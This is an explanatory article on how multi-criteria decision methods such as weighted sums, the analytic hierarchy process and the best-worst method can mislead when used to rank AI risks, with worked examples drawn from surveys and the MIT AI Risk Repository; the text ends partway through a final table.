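# How Multi-Criteria Decision Methods Can Fail When They Rank AI Risks

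## How multi-criteria methods turn judgements into a ranking of risks

A multi-criteria decision method combines ratings on several criteria into one score, ranking or class. Businesses, governments and health services use such methods to compare options that are good in some respects and bad in others. Companies, standards bodies and researchers now also apply them to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The options are then hazards, and the criteria are usually some mixture of how likely, how severe and how hard to detect each hazard is. The hazard at the top of the list is the one to treat first. The best-known method is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty in the 1970s, which works from comparisons of two items at a time.

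AI risks are worth ranking because no organisation can work on all of them at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 74 earlier frameworks that documented 1,725 risks and could sort most of them into 24 groups. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that trying to eliminate every negative risk can waste scarce resources, and that the highest risks call for the most urgent attention. The framework's *AI RMF Core* chapter (2023) lists prioritising risk treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources among the outcomes of good risk management.

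The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives similar advice for risks of every kind in its standard ISO 31000. There ISO (2018) tells organisations to set criteria for judging risk, compare the results of their analysis with those criteria, and write a treatment plan that states the order of treatment. Saeri and colleagues read the standard as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact. That goes further than its clauses on criteria, evaluation and treatment, which leave each organisation to decide how to determine the level of risk. NIST names the ingredients and likewise prescribes no formula. (Both texts are due to change: NIST is revising its framework, and ISO's *Risk management* page lists a third edition of the standard at the committee-draft stage.)

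So the organisation has to supply its own rule for combining judgements. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list multi-criteria analysis, cost-benefit analysis and decision trees as established aids for choosing between courses of action, such as deploying or delaying a system. They add that it remains largely untested whether these techniques suit the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

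### The weighted sum

Most of the methods follow the same steps. An organisation lists its hazards, commonly in a risk register, and chooses the criteria. Ratings for each hazard on each criterion come from experts or data. Because the ratings may be in different units, someone then normalises them, or rescales them so that they can go into one total. Each criterion gets a weight, a formula combines the weighted ratings, and the organisation uses the results to rank the hazards or sort them into tiers such as "high" and "low".

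Suppose a firm has three hazards in its register: a customer-service chatbot may leak personal data, a hiring tool may screen applicants unfairly, and an attacker may use a coding agent to break into the firm's network. The figures below are invented. The firm normalises each figure by dividing it by the largest in its column. It gives probability a weight of 0.3, loss 0.5 and detection time 0.2.

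| Hazard | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens | Days to detect | Normalised ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 40% | $2m | 10 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Unfair screening | 20% | $5m | 100 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Network break-in | 4% | $10m | 50 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.63 |

The break-in scores 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.63, which puts it first, slightly ahead of unfair screening at 0.60. If the firm moves a tenth of the total weight from loss to probability, so that each has a weight of 0.4, the break-in drops to 0.54 and falls behind unfair screening, which stays at 0.60. If the firm sorted its hazards into tiers and counted everything above 0.5 as high risk, both would be in the top tier under either set of weights.

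A weighted sum also differs from an expected loss. Multiplying probability by loss gives $0.8m a year for the data leak, $1.0m for unfair screening and $0.4m for the break-in, which now comes last. The rankings differ because a weighted sum includes points for severity even when the event is unlikely. A hazard with a possible loss of $10m and no chance of happening would still score 0.5 points in this scheme, enough to outrank the data leak. NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but this definition does not specify whether the composite should be a sum, a product or something else.

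### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

The break-in reached the top because its large loss made up for its low probability. Methods that let a good rating on one criterion offset a bad rating on another are called compensatory. The weights and the normalisation together determine how much of one criterion offsets a given amount of another. In the firm's original scheme, an extra $1m of loss adds 0.05 to the score, and so does an extra 6.7 percentage points of yearly probability. Few people who agree to weights of 0.5 and 0.3 would realise they had agreed to that trade-off. Multiplied scores are also compensatory, since doubling one factor cancels halving another.

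Under a non-compensatory rule, a good rating on one criterion cannot make up for an unacceptable rating on another. NIST's framework contains such a rule. If an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present or severe harms are already occurring, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk. Older safety fields set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

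Limits do not rank the hazards that pass, and they lead to very different treatment for two hazards that differ only slightly but fall on opposite sides of a limit. An organisation can combine limits with scoring by first removing whatever breaches a limit and then scoring the rest.

### The analytic hierarchy process

In the example above, the firm stated its weights directly. AHP derives both weights and ratings by having people judge which of two items matters more and by how much, which they may find easier.

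Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, turned the answers into numbers from 1 to 9. A 1 means that two items are equally important, 3 that one is weakly more important, 5 strongly, 7 demonstrably and 9 absolutely, with even numbers for answers in between. Saaty stopped at 9 partly because of experiments he cited in which people became confused when comparing more than seven objects, plus or minus two, at once. The numbers go into a pairwise comparison matrix, a table whose entries show how many times more important the row item is than the column item. If A scores 5 against B, then B scores 1/5 against A, and every item scores 1 against itself, so a table of *n* items requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements. Comparing eight risks takes 28 judgements and comparing 24 takes 276, for each criterion. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, advises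 keeping each group to about seven items and linking the groups afterwards.

Suppose an expert judges hazard A to be twice as severe as hazard B, B twice as severe as hazard C, and A four times as severe as C. These judgements are perfectly consistent, because two times two is four.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The aim is a priority vector, a set of weights that sum to 1. When the judgements agree perfectly, dividing each entry in any of the three columns by that column's total gives the same vector. The first column holds 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 7/4, so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

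Saaty's general method takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the matrix, all change by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The principal eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. For hazard A, the multiplication gives 1 × 4/7 + 2 × 2/7 + 4 × 1/7 = 12/7, which is three times its weight of 4/7. Hazards B and C give 6/7 and 3/7, also three times their weights. The eigenvalue is therefore 3, the number of hazards. Saaty proved that the largest eigenvalue equals the number of items exactly when the comparisons are consistent.

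The eigenvector is useful when the expert's answers are inconsistent. Suppose the expert calls A six times as severe as C and leaves the other two answers unchanged. The first column of the matrix now gives weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the second 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the third 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. The principal eigenvector, at 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, is a compromise among them. Its eigenvalue rises to about 3.02, and the excess over 3 is used to calculate the consistency ratio, AHP's measure of how far a set of comparisons departs from perfect agreement. Software normally calculates the eigenvector, but 1000minds' *What is the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)?*, a guide from a company that sells a rival method, explains how to do it in a spreadsheet. The user squares the matrix, adds up each row, divides the row totals by their sum, and repeats with the squared matrix until the weights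 stop changing.

AHP then combines these weights in a weighted sum. Suppose the same expert gives the three hazards the reverse weights for likelihood, 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and judges severity three times as important as likelihood. The criterion weights are then 3/4 for severity and 1/4 for likelihood. Hazard A scores 3/4 × 4/7 + 1/4 × 1/7, or about 0.46, against 0.29 for B and 0.25 for C. AHP is thus a compensatory method, however sophisticated the steps before the sum are. The analyst can normalise the weights on each criterion to sum to 1, as here, or divide them by the largest so that the top item gets 1. Saaty notes that the two versions can produce different rankings.

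Saaty tested the method on questions with known answers. In one test, people compared the distances of six cities from Philadelphia in pairs. Their judgements gave Cairo 26.3% of the summed distance and Tokyo 39.7%, while the true shares are 27.8% and 36.1%. The guesses were fairly accurate, but distance has a zero and a unit, and the results can be checked against an atlas. There is no comparable reference for checking judgements about the relative severity of harms such as lost privacy and mass unemployment.

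### What arithmetic a scale permits

Whether the sums above mean anything depends on the kind of numbers being added. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in the 1940s classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens's principle was to use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another.

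The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as "low, medium, high, critical", show only order, so they can be replaced with any others that preserve that order. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) gives the example of replacing the values 1 to *n* with their logarithms. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as deaths or dollars, has a true zero and only its unit is arbitrary, so it is the only one of the three on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

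Values on an interval scale can safely be added or averaged, but not multiplied. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), a paper on evaluating search engines, shows this with temperatures in Paris and Rome. Paris has the lower ordinary mean in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16). But its geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the readings together and taking a root, is higher than Rome's in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) and lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17).

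On an ordinal scale, even a ranking by arithmetic mean can depend on which numbers are assigned to the labels. Suppose three reviewers rate hazard X low, medium and critical, and rate hazard Y medium, high and high. If low, medium, high and critical are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, X averages 2.33 and Y 2.67, so Y ranks first. If they are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps their order, X averages 3.67 and Y 3.33, so X ranks first even though no reviewer has changed a rating. The median, which uses only order, puts Y first both times. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) states the general result that comparing two arithmetic means is meaningless on an ordinal scale. Normalising does not help, because dividing every number by the largest keeps the arbitrary gaps between them in the same proportions.

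Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rules. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) describes the argument over averaging ordinal data as more than 70 years old, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that software designers revived the typology without answering its classical critics. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) takes the milder position that whether an operation is appropriate depends on the statement somebody wants to make with it. An average of ordinal ratings may be good enough as a rough summary of what reviewers said, but it needs more justification when a ranking uses it to claim that X is a greater risk than Y.

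The firm's percentages, dollars and days were all on ratio scales, so its sums at least did not depend on how someone had numbered a set of labels. AHP also needs ratios. Saaty (1996) argues in *Ratio Scales Are Fundamental in Decision Making* that ratio scales play a unique role when a decision involves trade-offs across several levels of criteria. The 1977 method treats each answer from 1 to 9 as an estimate of the true ratio between two weights.

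Critics of these methods make three main complaints. The first is rank reversal, in which adding, removing or altering one option changes the order of two others. The second is that the scale is arbitrary. 1000minds objects that no theory ties the words "strongly more important" to the number 5 or explains why the numbers end at 9. The third is that people's pairwise comparisons often contradict one another, in which case no set of weights can match all their answers.

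## Six societal challenges of AI ranked by pairwise comparison

A small survey about AI gives an idea of how often people's pairwise comparisons contradict one another. For *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, Srđević (2025) sent a questionnaire to 52 people, most of them academic colleagues in 15 countries across Europe and the USA. It asked them to compare six challenges that AI poses for society, two at a time, on Saaty's scale, making 15 judgements each. Forty-four people completed it, and Srđević discarded six responses for inconsistency, leaving 38. Four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, which was then in development) made the same comparisons.

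Srđević derived each respondent's weights from the principal eigenvector, took the geometric mean of the 38 weights for each challenge (the 38th root of their product), and rescaled the six results to sum to 1. The table shows these group weights as reproduced in *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

| Challenge | 38 people | 4 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
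| Data privacy and security | 0.259 | 0.445 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 0.226 | 0.110 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.171 | 0.050 |
| Economic disruption | 0.166 | 0.225 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| Resource and infrastructure limitations | 0.085 | 0.101 |

Both groups put data privacy first. The study's abstract says that both also put social and cultural resistance last, but it ranks fifth by weight in each column. Srđević puts most emphasis on regulation, which people ranked third and the chatbots ranked last, and argues from this that AI governance has to allow for AI systems assessing issues differently from humans. Four chatbots' answers from 2024 are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and people put regulation ahead of economic disruption by only 0.005. ChatGPT was also not an independent judge, because Srđević had begun by asking it for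 a list of ten challenges and drew on its answers when choosing the six.

### The consistency ratio

The consistency ratio starts from the amount by which the principal eigenvalue, λ, exceeds the number of items, *n*. Saaty's consistency index turns this excess into an average:

consistency index = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

The index divides by *n* − 1 because it is the average of all the eigenvalues except the largest, with the sign changed. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here consists of *n* ones. If the largest eigenvalue is λ, the other *n* − 1 must add up to *n* − λ.

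A consistency index of 0.1 is hard to interpret by itself, because larger matrices allow more contradictions. Saaty therefore divided the index by a random index, the average consistency index of many matrices filled in at random from the same scale, to get the consistency ratio. A ratio of 0.10, the usual limit, means the judge's answers were a tenth as inconsistent as random ones. *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a random index of 1.252 for six items, so the limit corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 6.63.

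Of the 38 people Srđević kept, 24 had a ratio below the usual limit of 0.10 and 14 were above it, two of them at about 0.26. Srđević says the six discarded questionnaires were far above the limit and that a ratio over 0.10 can sometimes be acceptable, so the cut-off actually used was presumably above 0.26. Applying the usual limit strictly would have removed 20 of the 44 respondents. The respondents were professors, researchers and doctoral students answering 15 questions, which suggests that a longer list of AI risks would produce more contradictions.

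### Contradictions that the scale creates

Some of this inconsistency may come from the scale rather than the respondents. Suppose an expert believes hazard A is 5 times as severe as hazard B, and B is 5 times as severe as hazard C. To be consistent, the expert would have to rate A as 25 times as severe as C, but the scale stops at 9.

For three items, the principal eigenvalue is 1 plus the cube root of *t* plus the cube root of 1/*t*, where *t* is the product of the two steps divided by the direct comparison. Here *t* is 5 × 5 / 9 = 2.78, so the eigenvalue is 1 + 1.406 + 0.711 = 3.117. The consistency index is 0.117/2 = 0.0586. Dividing this by 0.58, the random index commonly used for three items, gives a ratio of 0.101, so the expert fails the consistency check. With the random index of 0.525 that Tu and colleagues use, the ratio is 0.112.

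Under the usual procedure, the analyst would now ask the expert to reconsider. Changing the second 5 to a 4 lowers the ratio to 0.061, well within the limit. But that change replaces a sincere answer with a less sincere one, and the 9, the answer furthest from the expert's real opinion, is still in the matrix.

The same thing can happen with six items, as in Srđević's questionnaire. Suppose a respondent thinks each challenge is three times as important as the next one down, and enters 9 wherever the true ratio is larger. Their opinions are perfectly coherent, but their matrix has an eigenvalue of about 7.01 and a consistency ratio of about 0.16. It is unknown whether any of Srđević's 20 respondents above the limit got there this way.

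The instructions may also have added some noise. Srđević translated "strongly more important" as 5 in one example for respondents and as 7 in the next (entered as 1/7 because the comparison ran the other way). Two people with identical opinions could therefore fill in different matrices by following different examples, and one person could use both numbers for the same strength of preference.

Defenders of the scale reply that AHP was never meant for cases like the 5-times-5 example. *Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026) describes the homogeneity axiom, Saaty's condition that the items in a comparison should differ by no more than roughly a factor of ten. For a wider spread, Saaty's remedy is to compare similar items in separate groups and then link the groups. The reply is fair, but the remedy is awkward to apply to AI risks. A list that contains both a chatbot's wrong refund and a failure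 of the power grid clearly breaks the condition. To sort that list into groups of similar size, the analyst must already know roughly how large the risks are, which is what the comparisons are supposed to establish.

### Consistent answers that may still be wrong

The most consistent person in the survey, with a consistency ratio of exactly zero, entered a 1 in every cell. The respondent explained to Srđević that any challenge left unmanaged could build up into the critical threat, so all six were equally important. This position was considered, but the ratio only compares a person's answers with one another. Someone who typed fifteen ones to get the task over with would also have scored zero, as would someone who carefully applied a mistaken view.

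Srđević reports two further measures of quality, neither of which uses outside evidence. The first is the distance between the judgements and the ratios of the resulting weights, which is another measure of consistency. The second is the distance between each person's weights and the group's. Srđević takes a small average distance as confirming the group's "competency and quality", though people who share an error also produce similar weights.

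Other research gives little reason to treat the ratio as a proxy for good judgement. *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) reviews 24 recent papers on the subject. In one, a simulation study by Sato and Tan, the ratio had no significant correlation with how well the rankings conformed (*p* = 0.638) or with how well the weights fitted human perception (*p* = 0.494), although this does not prove that no correlation exists. Another, by Bose, concluded that the limit of 0.10 errs in opposite directions for small and large matrices. The review also cites an analysis of 18 inconsistency indices, which found no generally accepted set of axioms for what such an index should measure.

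### Language models as judges

The four chatbots in Srđević's study had an average consistency ratio of 0.061, compared with 0.093 for the people. ChatGPT, DedaAI and Perplexity were all below 0.05, and only Gemini, at 0.123, was over the limit. As a group, the chatbots were more consistent than most of the professors. But their weights for regulation were less than a third of the human group's, and the consistency ratios don't show which group was nearer the truth.

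In *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI*, Svoboda and Lande (2024) replaced the entire human panel with seven "virtual experts" built from GPT-4, an OpenAI model since superseded. The panel's task was to choose defences for a corporate data centre against social engineering (attacks that trick staff into helping the attacker). A customised version of ChatGPT recommended the size of the panel and wrote the personas. The instructions for one of them, "Dr. Ava Chen", called for a balance of professionalism and approachability. The personas proposed the criteria, voted on them and filled in the comparison matrices, 147 of which compared the defences.

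*Automating Cybersecurity Decision‑Making with AI and the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025), a later account of the panel, reports a consistency ratio of 0.016 for the pooled comparisons of the main criteria. Employee training ranked first with a weight of 0.277, and intrusion detection ranked second with 0.224. The paper concludes that GPT-4 agents can emulate expert judgement at much lower cost than human panels.

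A consistency ratio of 0.016 is weak evidence that the panel emulates experts. The ratio was calculated after the panel's matrices were pooled by geometric mean, which can hide contradictions. For example, one expert might call hazard A 3 times as severe as B, B twice as severe as C, and A twice as severe as C. A second might answer 3, 1 and 9 for the same pairs. Each expert has a consistency ratio of about 0.12 and would fail the consistency test. But the geometric means of their answers are 3, 1.41 and 4.24, and since 3 × 1.41 = 4.24, the pooled ratio is zero. Seven personas running on one model also share that model's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people with separate careers. Showing that the panel emulates experts would require comparing its weights with those of experts.

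Maceika and colleagues propose a more modest role for language models, in which people make the judgements and the model explains in ordinary language which answers conflict and why. They contrast this with the many algorithms that adjust a matrix automatically until its consistency ratio is low. Some of these reach ratios below 0.0001 without anyone understanding the question better. The proposal addresses contradictions that come from misunderstanding, but it would not help an expert who needs a 25 on a scale that ends at 9.

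### The order-preservation objection

In *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method*, Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008) argue that using the eigenvector to derive weights can cause problems even when the judgements are acceptable. They propose a condition of order preservation with two parts. If a person judges one item more important than another, the first should get the larger weight. And if the person judges that A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's to D's.

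Their first example has five items, labelled A to E here. The last three columns give the eigenvector weights, the geometric-mean weights explained below, and an alternative set from Bana e Costa and Vansnick.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Eigenvector | Geometric mean | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.426 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.281 | 0.284 | 0.275 |
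| C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.195 |
| D | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| E | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

The person said that D exceeds E by more (7) than A exceeds D (5). The eigenvector weights reverse this order, with A's weight 4.22 times D's and D's 3.74 times E's. The alternative weights preserve it, with ratios of 3.08 for A to D and 6.25 for D to E. The consistency ratio is 0.05, so an analyst using AHP would have accepted the matrix.

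The consistency ratio can also be low when no weights preserve the order of the judgments. In another example from Bana e Costa and Vansnick, a person rates A over C at 5, B over D at 3, C over D at 3 and A over B at 2. To preserve this order, the weights must make A/C larger than B/D, and C/D larger than A/B. No weights can meet both conditions, because multiplying the two larger ratios gives A/D, and so does multiplying the two smaller ones. The full five-item matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.03, lower than in any of the examples where suitable weights exist.

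In the five-item example, all three sets of weights put the items in the same order, A to E, and the violation concerns only the spacing between them. Spacing starts to affect the order when an analyst multiplies the weights by criterion weights and adds the products, as a full AHP model does. Srđević suggests that the problem did not arise in the survey because the survey had a single matrix and no separate criteria. This seems mistaken, since Bana e Costa and Vansnick demonstrate the problem on single matrices throughout.

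Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replied that the condition uses only direct judgements, not the ratios implied by the rest of the matrix. The person put D at 7 times E, but also put A at 9 times E and 5 times D, which implies that D is only 1.8 times E. The comparisons with B imply a ratio of 2.25, and those with C imply 4. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 3.26, close to the eigenvector's 3.74. On this view, the 7 is an outlier, and the eigenvector's ratio should be lower.

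Saaty's own test of the method gives the reply some support. He had people compare the wealth of seven countries, and the eigenvector weights came remarkably close to the real national product figures, as Bana e Costa and Vansnick acknowledge. The weights violated order preservation five times, but a method that preserves every stated order can also preserve the judge's mistakes.

But Korhonen's calculations suggest another explanation for the five-item example. To see what would happen if the 7 were correct, Korhonen replaced the other judgements about E with values consistent with it, which were 35 for A, 28 for B and 14 for C. The resulting weights satisfied the condition. All three values are above 9, the maximum on Saaty's scale. The person may have answered 9, 9 and 8 because the scale didn't go high enough. If so, the indirect evidence against the 7 comes from answers that the scale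 kept too low. The matrix alone cannot show which explanation is right, so somebody would have to ask the person.

Tu and colleagues offer a repair that starts by testing, from the judgements alone, whether order-preserving weights exist. This requires that whenever the judgement of A against C is larger than that of B against D, the judgement of A against B is also larger than that of C against D. The impossible example fails this test because 5 is larger than 3 but 2 is not larger than 3. Their procedure then finds the smallest possible number of violations and, among the weights that achieve it, picks those that deviate least from the judgements. Where violations are unavoidable, they use a second model to suggest the smallest changes to the judgements, and they advise going back to the person who made the original judgements.

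Their version of the condition is stricter because it also requires equal judgements to produce equal ratios. Under this rule, the five-item matrix cannot be repaired. The person gave both A and B a 9 against E, so A and B need equal weights, but also judged A to be twice as important as B. The likely cause is again the scale's upper limit. An analyst who applied the repair automatically would be fitting weights to answers that the scale had distorted.

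### Eigenvector or geometric mean

The main alternative to the eigenvector method is the geometric mean method, which takes the geometric mean of the entries in each item's row of the matrix and rescales the results to sum to 1. Both methods give the same weights when the judgements are perfectly consistent or when there are only three items. In the five-item example, the two sets of weights differ by at most 0.004, and the geometric mean also violates order preservation, with ratios of 4.34 and 3.80. Switching methods therefore does not answer Bana e Costa and Vansnick's criticism.

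The choice between the geometric mean and the eigenvector has more effect when a matrix is less consistent. Suppose an expert knows hazards A, B and D well and judges A to be 3 times as severe as B and 9 times as severe as D, and B to be 4 times as severe as D. The expert has no opinion on a fourth hazard, C, and enters 1 in every comparison with it. The geometric mean gives B a weight of 0.226 and C 0.210, while the eigenvector gives B 0.211 and C 0.220, which reverses their order. The consistency ratio is about 0.20, which is over the limit but lower than those of two respondents whom Srđević kept.

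Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, tested the methods on 50,000 random matrices of each size. They counted how often the weights put two items in the opposite order to their direct comparison. For six items, this happened in 36.75% of pairs with the eigenvector and 32.67% with the geometric mean. Random weights would contradict half the pairs. Experts' comparisons are much more consistent than random matrices, so the percentages, and probably the gap between the methods, would be smaller in practice.

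The geometric mean also has a theoretical advantage. The eigenvector method sometimes produces weights even though others would fit every judgement at least as well and some judgements better. Geometric-mean weights never have this defect and are simpler to calculate, which makes them the safer default. If the choice of method changes the ranking, though, the weights are too close to support either order.

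### Leaving out the inconsistent respondents

Regulation and economic disruption, at 0.171 and 0.166, may be too close to call for a different reason, which is that one more respondent could have swapped them. The study does not calculate this, but Srđević's way of combining the weights makes it possible. Dividing regulation's group weight by economic disruption's gives 1.03. Raising this to the 38th power gives the product of all 38 people's individual ratios of regulation to economic disruption, which is about 3.1 (or 2.5 to 3.9, given the rounding of the published weights). An extra respondent who considered economic disruption four times as important as regulation would therefore have put it third. The four chatbots, as a group, rated it 4.5 times as important.

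If included, the six discarded respondents could also have reversed the order with much milder opinions, by rating economic disruption about 1.2 times as important as regulation on average. First place was far more secure, because for ethics to overtake data privacy, the six would have had to rate it about 2.4 times as important. Srđević does not report how the six ranked the challenges, so it is unknown whether excluding them changed the result. The respondent who rated everything equal did not affect the order, because equal weights multiply every challenge's total by the same amount.

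It can make sense to leave people out, because someone who misread the instructions or answered at random adds only noise, and a high ratio is one of the few available warnings. But the filter may exclude some opinions more often than others. An expert who thinks one AI risk is far greater than the rest will repeatedly choose the top of the scale and tend to look inconsistent, while an expert who thinks all risks are about equal never will. A strict limit could therefore remove the people with the most extreme views and make the group's weights look more moderate than expert opinion is. Srđević's data do not show this happening, but anyone running such a survey could check by publishing the ranking with and without the excluded answers.

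### Fuzzy AHP and the best-worst method

Fuzzy AHP replaces each number with a range. "Moderately more important" might become (2, 3, 4), where 3 is the best estimate and 2 and 4 are the limits. This suits people who are unsure what number to attach to a word, but the analyst has to choose the ranges. *Comparative Sensitivity Analysis of Some Fuzzy AHP Methods* (Vinogradova-Zinkevič, 2023) cites a review of 109 articles that found 34 different nine-level scales and 43 five-level ones. Some researchers define "strong" as (4, 5, 6) and others as (3, 5, 7). "Extreme" can be (9, 9, 9) or (7, 9, 11), and the upper limit of even the wider range is well below 25.

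In earlier tests by Vinogradova-Zinkevič and colleagues, extent analysis, a widely used technique for calculating weights, gave some criteria a weight of zero when there were five to seven criteria. A list of six AI challenges falls in that range, and a weight of zero would drop a challenge from the ranking even though nobody had called it unimportant. Fuzzy versions of the geometric mean have done better in comparisons of the techniques.

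The best-worst method, which Rezaei introduced in 2015, requires fewer judgements than comparing every pair. A person picks the most and least important items, compares the most important with all the others, and compares all the others with the least important. This takes 2*n* − 3 judgements for *n* items, which is 9 for Srđević's six challenges and 45 instead of 276 for a list of 24 AI risks. A computer then finds the weights that minimise the largest deviation from any judgement.

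Rezaei reports that the best-worst method produced more consistent judgements than AHP in an experiment. Some of that advantage may come from using fewer comparisons. With six items, a full set of AHP judgements could contradict itself in any of 20 groups of three, while the best-worst method checks only four, one for each item between the best and the worst. Fewer questions reduce fatigue, and Rezaei argues that two fixed reference points also help people answer more carefully, because the pull of the high one offsets that of the low one. Even if both effects are real, the lower inconsistency could still overstate how much the judgements improved.

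The method keeps Saaty's scale from 1 to 9, so it doesn't help the expert whose true ratio is 25. With three hazards, it requires the same three judgements as AHP. Rezaei accepts that the scale can compress strong opinions, but defends it with the homogeneity axiom and recommends checking how robust the results are. The method would have mattered more to the respondent who rated all six challenges equal, because they would have had to name a best and a worst. Rezaei counts this as an advantage, because people tend to spread weights too evenly. But someone who sincerely believed that all six could become critical would have had to start the questionnaire with an answer they thought was false.

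## Adding or splitting an entry in an AI risk register

All the methods described so far start from a finished list of items. Whoever draws up a list of AI risks has a lot of freedom in how to divide them. Misinformation, for example, could be one entry or five. This choice matters more than it should in AHP, because the standard version of the method is prone to rank reversal.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, the review of 74 frameworks mentioned earlier, is a good example of such a list. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain it as a public database. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they extracted the risks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They recorded no likelihood or severity, so the repository does not rank the risks. But they suggest using its categories to set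 priorities once experts have rated them, and an organisation could easily use AHP to do this.

### How the repository arrived at 24 categories

Slattery and colleagues began with an existing taxonomy of risks from language models with 20 subcategories. They coded 100 risks with it, found that many did not fit, and produced a second draft with 24. After coding another 100 risks, they had a third draft with 22. By then they had combined stereotyping with misrepresentation, and lethal autonomous weapons no longer had a separate entry. The published version covers those weapons under cyberattacks and weapons. After coding the remaining 577 risks, they split "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" because it covered both how a system behaves and what it can do. They moved the abilities into a new subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which brought the total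 to 23.

The first public version, in August 2024, and the second both had these 23 subdomains, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The twenty-fourth, multi-agent risks, covers harm from AI systems interacting with one another. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists it among the changes in the update that brought the total to 65 frameworks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates that update to April 2025. Version 4, in December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risks but no subdomain.

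These decisions were sensible, but others could reasonably have decided differently. Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not mutually exclusive. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or under malicious actors, and a single reviewer put each risk in whichever category seemed most relevant. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The split also had consequences, because dangerous capabilities later ranked first for expected severity in the expert survey summarised in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

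### One copy changes the leader

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, published the standard example of how adding an option can change an AHP ranking. Barzilai and Golany (1991) reproduce it in full in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*. Belton and Gear rate three options, A, B and C, on three equally weighted criteria, using perfectly consistent pairwise comparisons. They then add a fourth option, D, an exact copy of B.

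The numbers in the table below are theirs, but the hazard and criterion names are invented, and nobody has rated these AI risks this way. Hazard B is the repository's misalignment entry before the split, and D is the entry split from it. Both have the same ratings, on the assumption that experts would rate each as they rated the original.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Score, three entries | Score, four entries |
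|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. False information | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B. Misaligned AI | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C. Toxic content | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D. Dangerous capabilities | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |
| Total of A, B and C | 11 | 11 | 18 | | |
| Total of all four | 20 | 12 | 27 | | |

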